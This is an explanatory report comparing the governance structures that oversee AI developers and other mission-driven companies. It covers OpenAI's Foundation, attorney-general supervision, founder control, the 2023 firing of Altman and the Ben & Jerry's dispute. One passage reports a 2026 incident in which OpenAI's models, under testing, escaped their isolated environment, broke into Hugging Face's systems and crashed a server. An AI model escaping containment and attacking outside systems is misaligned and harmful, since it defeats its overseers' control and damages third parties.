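OpenAI's charter also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore stockholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance the two. The Foundation is a stockholder, so the rule should also stop directors from treating the grant money it would lose through delay as a reason to hurry.

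How much caution the rule produces depends on what directors think the mission requires. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has previously suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. A director who believes that could approve a quick release while considering only humanity's interests. Critics also point out that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried told Gioino that this matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. He is probably right about the legal effect, but keeping the word would have helped anyone arguing for delay.

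The rule also applies only to "safety and security". OpenAI has not published its definition of those words, the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. A lobbying campaign against AI regulation would probably fall outside the rule, as the coalition complained in 2025.

An incident in the summer of 2026 raised doubts about whether the committee learns of dangers in time. During testing, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its tests of their hacking abilities. Not For Private Gain could not find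 out whether anyone told the committee before the attack. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it could have intervened if it had known.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that any staff help them oversee the company. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation has less excuse for a lack of staff than Anthropic's trustees would, because the memorandum requires the company to give it the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. The Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable, so the Foundation could presumably ask for its own safety researchers.

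The committee gained expertise in September 2026 when Christiano, an AI safety specialist and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

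### What the attorneys general can do

Delaware and California supervise the Foundation because it is a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, can therefore sue guardians who neglect the mission, which no member of the public can do at Anthropic. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state.

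Both officials spent more than a year examining OpenAI's plans before agreeing not to object. Bonta's office said it had won concessions to protect the charity's assets, give priority to safety and keep OpenAI in California, in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The California memorandum goes into more detail than Delaware's published summary, and it gives the state several ways to keep watching:

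- The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change and send the Foundation the bill.
- Directors who lead on the Foundation's strategy must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter.
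- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

If the notice leaves out material facts, it does not count as filed and the 21-day period does not start. By comparison, before Anthropic's listing the trust got five days' notice of a sale of control, and no public official got any.

The attorney general receives notice but has no veto. The memorandum sends disputes to a San Francisco court, where a judge would have to find that OpenAI had broken a promise or that the Foundation's directors had broken their duties. A court will not usually overturn a poor decision that directors made honestly and carefully, so the supervision works best against neglect, disloyalty and broken promises.

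Much of OpenAI's arrangement depends on information the public cannot see. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. It confirmed that OpenAI was keeping five and presumed that it was keeping another eight. It found that OpenAI might be breaking three: the rule that only the mission counts in decisions about safety, the duty to give the Foundation adequate resources, and the promise of a majority of independent directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. One of these was the promise to appoint a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, which OpenAI met a few days later by appointing Christiano, about six weeks before the deadline. The first annual report, due in late October, had not yet appeared.

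Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. The Los Angeles Times reported that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Those laws also apply to ordinary companies, so Bonta could bring a similar case against Anthropic or Meta. His powers over charities would matter more if he wanted a court to make the Foundation's directors supervise the company properly.

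Public supervision also has weaknesses. Voters elect both attorneys general, and a successor might care less about AI or use the office to pressure OpenAI on an unrelated political matter. OpenAI is also a large employer and taxpayer in California, and keeping its headquarters there was one of Bonta's conditions. An official who wants a company to stay may be reluctant to act against it, though the November lawsuit suggests that any reluctance on Bonta's part was brief.

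### What a listing might change at OpenAI

OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Around the end of September, Altman said the company had no particular timeline and that safety work on its next models mattered more, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any change to the Class N shares for the listing. The coalition has asked it to confirm that those shares and the safety committee's contract will both remain in place.

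OpenAI could not easily copy Anthropic's founder share. A new share that could vote for directors would need the OpenAI Foundation's written approval. If it materially reduced the rights of the Class N shares, the Foundation would also have to give California 21 days' notice before approving it. Anthropic added its founder share, Class F, between two drafts of its prospectus and did not need any public official's agreement.

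If the Foundation keeps its right to elect every director, the listed company would presumably count as a controlled company, as Anthropic does. But it could make little use of the exemptions that come with that status, because OpenAI has promised California a majority of independent directors and wholly independent audit, pay and nominating committees.

OpenAI and the attorney general can end these promises by agreeing in writing to terminate the memorandum. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI struggled to list at a reasonable valuation because of its structure, he would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. Investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic's shares makes such trouble less likely, though they might be more nervous about OpenAI's guardian, which appoints every director and which stockholders cannot vote to abolish.

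### Founders with most of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through an ordinary dual-class structure. He owns about 13% of the company, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, which has given him about 61% of the vote in recent years. He can elect and remove the whole board, and he is also its chairman and the chief executive. A proposal to give every share one vote has come up at Meta's annual meetings for about a decade, and his votes defeat it each time.

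Zuckerberg's control protects Meta well against hostile buyers and impatient investors. Nobody could stop him from delaying a model for a year of safety testing, or make him do so. Meta's directors owe duties to the company and its stockholders, who can sue them, but Meta has no stated public benefit to balance against profit. Some of the protection would outlast his control, because Meta's charter divides the board into three groups with staggered terms once the ten-vote shares no longer carry a majority. Anthropic's board would be divided in much the same way if its founders' share lapsed.

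SpaceX has gone further in the same direction. The rocket company, whose chief executive is Musk, went public in 2026 after absorbing xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* describes shares with ten votes each that give Musk a clear majority, and exemptions that let a controlled company do without an independent board or pay committee. Musk had moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware court struck down his pay package at Tesla, his car company. A higher court later overturned that ruling.

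The move affects enforcement because Texas law has, since 2025, let a listed company require stockholders to own as much as 3% of its shares before they can sue directors on its behalf. Few investors could afford 3% of a company as large as SpaceX. At Anthropic, a stockholder with $2 million of stock can sue over how directors balance profit and the public benefit.

Investors have also lost some of their usual leverage to demand governance changes when a company first sells shares to the public. Whitehead points out that Nasdaq now lets a very large newly listed company join its main index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Funds that track the index must then buy the shares whatever they think of the company's governance.

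Whitehead grants that there are reasons for founder control. Most of the banks that failed in the 2008 financial crisis had met the standards for good governance on paper, and short-term pressure from the markets can discourage innovation. A founder with secure control can also act quickly in an emergency, but everything then depends on one person's judgement. Nobody can outvote the chief executive at SpaceX or Meta. Reuters contrasts SpaceX's concentration of power in Musk with Anthropic's plan, which spreads the founders' votes among seven people who can outvote the chief executive.

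xAI's history shows how little benefit status means without a guardian. Musk set the company up in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of Delaware's form. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed the company had dropped the status by May 2024, apparently without announcing it. Around the same time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Dropping the status was legal, and at a private company whose founder has the votes, there is hardly anyone to object.

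The same change would be much harder at OpenAI, where the Foundation must approve any change to the mission and notify California first. Anthropic is somewhere in between, because the trust's directors could oppose the change before it reached a stockholder vote.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a division of Alphabet and has no shareholders or special share of its own. Under Alphabet's charter, holders of Class A and Class B shares vote together on everything, including the election of directors. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own enough of them to hold slightly more than half of the total vote together. Neither could control the company without support from the other or from other stockholders.

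When Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never publicly named the members. Over the following years, DeepMind's founders negotiated for a new legal structure, similar to those that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed and that DeepMind's leaders had told staff the month before. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, which tied DeepMind more closely to Google's products.

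The founders had little bargaining power because they had already sold the company. Alphabet owned the laboratory, was paying for its expensive research and would have received little in return for giving up control. Anthropic's early investors knew about the planned trust when they invested, and OpenAI's nonprofit existed before the company had any investors. Fried told Gioino he thought Anthropic had chosen its structure freely, while OpenAI's grew out of its early decision to be a nonprofit and its later need for funds.

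Alphabet's arrangement protects DeepMind's researchers from some outside pressure. DeepMind does not have to sell shares, and Alphabet's other profits can pay for work that earns nothing for years. But if DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Alphabet's chief executive about releasing a model, Alphabet could overrule or replace them. They could only appeal to Alphabet's board or resign.

### Newer laboratories and a state's share

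Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, both founded after their founders left OpenAI following the crisis of 2023, have not copied its structure. According to Gioino, neither company adopted a guardian. Both founders knew from experience what such a body can do, because Sutskever had been on the board that dismissed Altman and Murati briefly replaced him.

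Murati protected her control of her company, a public benefit corporation, through its board. The Information reported in 2025 that her vote would outweigh those of all the other directors together, which Delaware law allows. On a board of five, for example, she might have five votes and the other directors four in total. She could then outvote investors even if they held most of the seats, but no similar arrangement would protect the public benefit from her.

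China has used special shares for a different purpose. In 2021 a fund backed by the Chinese state took 1% of the main domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao models, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. This is close to the traditional golden share. It gives a public authority a representative on the board, which neither Delaware nor California has at OpenAI, but the director answers to the government and has no duty to protect the public from the government's own uses of AI.

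## What has happened when similar bodies used their power?

Few companies give a body with a mission the legal power to override investors, and such bodies have rarely used it in a serious dispute. The most famous attempt was in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman and reinstated him five days later.

### Five days at OpenAI

At that time the nonprofit's directors had complete control of the for-profit company. They chose their own successors and had no duty to earn money for investors, and the company had told investors so. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that the company advised them in writing to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had nonetheless committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the business.

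The board had six members: Altman, chair Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. At noon on 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders told Altman on a video call that he had lost both his job and his board seat. Brockman resigned the same day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

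Safety seems to have been part of the reason OpenAI's board fired Altman. Press reports described directors who thought he was bringing products to market too quickly and telling them too little. They had learned about ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that personal dislike may also have played a part.

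Microsoft learned of Altman's firing minutes before the public did. It publicly promised to work with Murati but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did the investment firm Thrive Capital and other investors. OpenAI's senior managers also negotiated with the board for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not include letting the company die. One of them replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That was probably a correct reading of the nonprofit's purpose, but it is unlikely to have reassured people whose jobs depended on the company.

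On 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff they stood by their decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there with colleagues. The next day 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman.

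The board gave way on 22 November and reinstated Altman as chief executive, though he did not rejoin the board until the following March. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

### What staff, investors and cloud suppliers can do

OpenAI's directors could lawfully have refused to reinstate Sam Altman. Nobody had outvoted them or beaten them in court. They would have kept control of a company with a famous name and some very good models, but perhaps only 70 employees would have stayed.

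A board can choose a company's officers, but it cannot make anyone keep working for them. The employees' threat to leave OpenAI was unusually credible because one rich employer had offered to hire them along with Altman, so they could sign the letter without much fear of losing their income. Many also owned a stake in the business. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review that described such employees as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about the social mission. That may be too cynical about OpenAI's staff, some of whom presumably trusted Altman more than they trusted a board that had explained so little.

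Microsoft was an investor, the supplier of OpenAI's computing power and, for a few days, the likely next employer of its staff. It could influence the directors without cutting off computing power, because they had to consider how OpenAI would train and run models if relations with Microsoft broke down. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar, expects technology companies to use such influence for their own ends, at the expense of safety. He makes a similar point about venture capital funds, which supply money in stages and can make the next stage depend on a change of course, and about founders who are too valuable to lose.

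A company can reduce some of these pressures. It could sign a cloud agreement that stays in force whoever is chief executive, or keep enough cash to operate for two years without new investment. It could do much less to keep staff from leaving for a competitor, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that would prevent it.

The directors also made their own position worse. They gave their largest partner almost no warning, and the interim chief executive they had chosen turned against them within three days. They never gave the staff enough detail about Altman's conduct to judge it for themselves. A board with a committed successor and a detailed explanation might have held out longer, although winning back 91% of the staff would have been hard. Toner and McCauley concluded that the problem went beyond their own handling of it, and in May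 2024 they argued in The Economist that AI companies must not govern themselves.

The nonprofit kept its legal control after the crisis, but most of the people who had tried to use its power lost their board seats.

### The slower defeat at Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, accepted a takeover by the consumer goods group Unilever in 2000 on the condition that it kept an independent board. Nine of the eleven seats went to directors who elected one another, and Unilever filled the other two. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever controlled finances and operations and chose the chief executive.

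Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The board said it had stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. But in May 2021 the board decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the integrity of the brand, and in July, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The chief executive, whom Unilever had chosen, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", which the board had not wanted. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law did not allow the licensee to refuse to sell in the settlements while selling elsewhere, so ending sales in the West Bank probably meant leaving Israel too.

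At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. The licensee, Avi Zinger, sued, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz bought shares in Unilever and joined its board. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The attempt by Ben & Jerry's own board to end those sales had helped bring about this settlement.

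Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever and won some concessions when they settled in December 2022. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Fortune (2024). Unilever could object to her choices on reasonable grounds, and an arbitrator ruled in March 2024 that it had done so. After Unilever rejected her next choices too, the board went back to court that November.

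Unilever could then put pressure on the board without changing its formal powers. In March 2025 it began the process that removed the chief executive, Dave Stever, whom the board supported. The independent directors call this retaliation, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026), while Unilever says he resigned voluntarily. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, saying that the trustees were resisting an audit.

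In December 2025, as Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into the Magnum Ice Cream Company, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026, six of the eight board members had gone, leaving two linked to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

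The directors thought the 2000 merger agreement protected them from removal. In a court filing that the foundation published as *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), they cited a clause that barred Unilever from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. Magnum had instead changed who was eligible to serve, which had much the same effect as removing them.

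In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). They could still challenge the new eligibility rules. Days later the company named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace the foundation. Ben Cohen, one of the founders, said the company had added the directors improperly, while its spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

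News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture* reports that Magnum filed counterclaims in September, accusing Mittal of breaching her duties and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers call the filing part of a campaign of intimidation. The founders have since discussed moving the brand to employee ownership, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*, but Magnum says the brand is not for sale. The court could still restore some of the old directors' rights, but for now the owner has the board it wanted, about five years after the dispute became public.

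### Fried's case against guardians

Fried and Reiter use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually say that guardians will do too little, because they have no incentive to resist founders, investors and staff. Fried and Reiter agree but think guardians may also do too much, because nobody can dismiss them and they have no bonus or share price by which to judge how well they are serving the mission. Fried and Reiter therefore expect some guardians to cause "double trouble", harming investors while setting back their own cause. They count only three companies with such guardians and think this has already happened at two, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI.

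Ben & Jerry's is the paper's stronger example, since the board clearly got the opposite of what it wanted in Israel. The harm to investors is harder to measure. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value soon after the announcement, but it also published disappointing results at about the same time. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when even more unrelated news could have moved the price. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

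After the failed dismissal at OpenAI, Altman stayed, most of the directors who had removed him left, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety, including Sutskever, later started competing companies. Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI "may well" be less safe as a result. But without guardians Altman would have stayed anyway, and Sutskever might have left over the same disagreements, so it is hard to say how much of this the failed attempt caused.

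Magnum in effect removed the Ben & Jerry's directors, although Fried told Gioino that they "couldn't easily be removed". OpenAI's staff and partners did the same to OpenAI's board in only five days, without any legal power over it. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of Magnum's move is still in dispute and that everyone had treated the Ben & Jerry's directors as immovable for more than four years while the damage mounted. Still, the two cases suggest that guardians are strongly constrained with or without an override. An override might be a better constraint than a mass walkout, because investors could use it without wrecking the company.

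Stockholders with a lot of money at stake may use their override without waiting to find out whether a danger is real. At OpenAI, some investors were pressing for Altman's return within a day of his dismissal, before anybody outside the board could have known how serious its concerns were. This weakens the argument that stockholders would leave the override alone when humanity is really at risk, because they would either agree with the guardians or fear public anger.

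Fried and Reiter also doubt that one or two companies with guardians can do much for society, because competitors will pursue whatever those companies give up. This is a fair reason not to expect too much from Anthropic's trust. It applies less to accidents that a developer causes itself, such as a model escaping during a test, because more caution at that company could prevent them.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

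Charitable bodies have controlled large listed companies for decades without this sort of conflict. The Hershey Trust, which supports a school in Pennsylvania, has about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and appoints every director. Its trustees choose their own successors, as Anthropic's do. But their duty is to keep the school funded, so they generally want what other stockholders want.

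The trust's best-known use of its power was its attempt to sell Hershey in 2002. A sale fit a duty to earn money, because a school that depends on one company for its income is exposed if chocolate sales fall. But many people in Pennsylvania had an interest in the company staying as it was, and the trust dropped the plan in the face of strong opposition. It did so even though it had more than enough votes to approve a sale and Hershey's other investors had little reason to object, since a buyer would normally have paid them a premium.

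The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff studied the episode in 2008 as evidence of agency costs, the losses that arise when people who manage something for others follow different preferences. Fried and Reiter cite this study to qualify their own claim that the trust and the investors want the same things. The case suggests that local or public pressure does not always support a trust's mission, since here it arguably worked against the school, the trust's only beneficiary.

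The Novo Nordisk Foundation is the clearest case of a body that used its power and kept control. It appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, and in 2025 it replaced much of the board. The new directors took over without a staff revolt or investor campaign like those that defeated OpenAI's board.

Several differences probably account for this. The foundation depends on the company's profits to pay for medical research and other charitable work, so investors had less reason to fear that it would sacrifice the business. The chief executive's job was not the immediate issue. Danish law also entitles employees to one director for every two that the shareholders elect, and employees with seats on the board may be less likely to see a walkout as their only way to be heard.

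At Hershey and Novo Nordisk, a controlling body with a large financial interest used its votes on questions about the business. Neither body had to decide whether to give up billions in profit to reduce a danger to the public, which is the kind of decision Anthropic's trust is meant for.

### What research on foundation-owned companies can show

Foundations control many Danish companies, including Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Research by Steen Thomsen, a Danish scholar of corporate governance, and colleagues including the law professor Henry Hansmann broadly supports the view that such companies can last a long time and earn returns comparable to those of other companies. This is evidence against the idea that a company must decline unless its controlling owner wants to get rich.

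How durable foundation-owned companies look depends heavily on which companies they are compared with. Suppose that 1,000 companies start in the same year and 100 are still profitable thirty years later. If the founders of ten of those 100 then leave their shares to foundations, the ten will look much more durable than the original 1,000, even if the foundations do nothing. A fair comparison would use the other 90 survivors, matched by size and industry.

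Survival is also a slightly odd measure here because many companies stop existing when somebody buys them, often at a good price. A foundation with most of the votes can refuse every bid, so its company will tend to survive longer whether or not it is better run. Profitability avoids this problem but doesn't measure whether a company pursues a mission that costs money. A foundation-owned company could do well on both measures while ignoring its public purpose entirely.

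The legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg distinguish nonprofits that control a company to earn income from those that control one to make it pursue a mission. According to Fried and Reiter, Eldar and Ørberg concluded that the Novo Nordisk Foundation owns its company "primarily for profit". Anthropic's trust earns nothing from Anthropic, so it belongs in the mission group, about which there is very little evidence.

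A foundation that lives on dividends will notice quickly if the company is badly run, and has a strong reason to act. The trust does not live on dividends, so it has no such warning, but it can ignore a fall in profit that would frighten a foundation with hospitals and laboratories to pay for.

A foundation that wants to keep its majority of the votes can't let its company raise too much capital by selling voting stock, so the company has to grow largely out of its own profits. Anthropic's trust doesn't lose its seats when the company sells more shares. But while a profitable brewer can mostly ignore what investors think of its controlling owner, Anthropic probably can't ignore what they think of its trust, because it has huge computing commitments to fund.

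The bodies closest in legal form to Anthropic's trust avoid the problem because their companies have no outside investors who bought shares for profit. At the clothing company Patagonia, a purpose trust holds all the voting shares and a nonprofit holds the rest. At the German engineering group Bosch, one body holds about 93% of the votes, and a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the equity without control. Both arrangements separate voting control from financial ownership much as Anthropic's does.

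### Which case does Anthropic most resemble?

The table compares the bodies on the features that seem to have mattered. The last row describes the position since Anthropic's listing.

| Controlling body | Directors it chooses | Its financial interest | Could the mission require a large loss of profit? | How insiders could resist it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit, 2023 | All | Profits above a cap on investors' returns | Yes | Threaten to leave together |
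| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Nine of eleven, on a board with limited powers | None | Yes | The owner controlled the budget, the chief executive and, in the end, the bylaws |
| Hershey Trust | All | Large | Hardly | Mostly by persuasion |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | A majority | Large | Hardly | Through directors whom employees elect |
| Anthropic's trust | Four of seven, one with a committee's consent | None | Yes | Threaten to leave, or vote with the founders to end the trust |

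A sudden crisis at Anthropic would most resemble the one at OpenAI. If the trust's directors managed to dismiss Dario Amodei over the release of a model, Anthropic's employees could write the same kind of letter that OpenAI's employees did. Amazon and Google supply computing to Anthropic, hold large stakes in it and could hire many of its researchers, so either could act as Microsoft did. Anthropic's board would also face pressure from the stock market, which OpenAI's board did not, because the share price would probably fall within minutes.

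Unlike Altman, the founders would also have votes. If all seven agreed, they could apparently end the trust with the employees' support. But Delaware law normally requires at least ten days' notice of a stockholder meeting, and OpenAI's staff produced their letter on the third day. If Anthropic's employees overwhelmingly backed Amodei, the dispute might be over before a vote could take place.

The founders' votes could still make the outcome less destructive. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to ruin the company to defeat the board. Anthropic's founders and employees could instead promise to stay while a vote took place, giving the trustees a few weeks to explain themselves. If the trustees had good evidence, one founder might refuse to end the trust, which would save it.

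The staff might not side with the chief executive. Many people joined Anthropic because of its concern about safety, and some would probably side with the trustees if they believed the accusation. A letter from half the employees would put much less pressure on the board than one from 91%. The trustees would therefore need to give reasons that employees could check, which would be hard if the evidence involved a dangerous capability they did not want to publicise.

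A slow dispute would look more like Ben & Jerry's. The trustees depend on Anthropic for information and, as Fried and Reiter understand it, for modest funding to cover the trust's expenses. Leaders who had lost patience with the trustees could tell them less, delay a nomination, and wait for tired trustees to leave. Fried and Reiter listed Daniela Amodei, and not Chris Liddell, among the four directors the trust had chosen by April 2026. If their list was right, a founder held one of the trust's seats even before the listing gave the founders their majority of the general vote.

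Magnum's term limits suggest a risk that the founders could remove a Class T director they opposed without a vote of the Class T share. Delaware lets a company set qualifications for directors in its bylaws, which stockholders can normally amend. Since the listing, the founders have had enough general votes to pass an ordinary amendment by themselves. They could, for example, bar anyone who had served for more than two years.

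A court might well strike down such a rule if its purpose was to defeat the trust's rights, and the charter may forbid it. Before the listing, the charter had several such protections. For example, the company needed the trust's consent to change the size of the board, unless the trust would elect at least half of any new directors. To avoid the fate of the Ben & Jerry's board, trustees should check that the present charter protects them against new eligibility rules, and that they can sue in the trust's own name if somebody adopts one.
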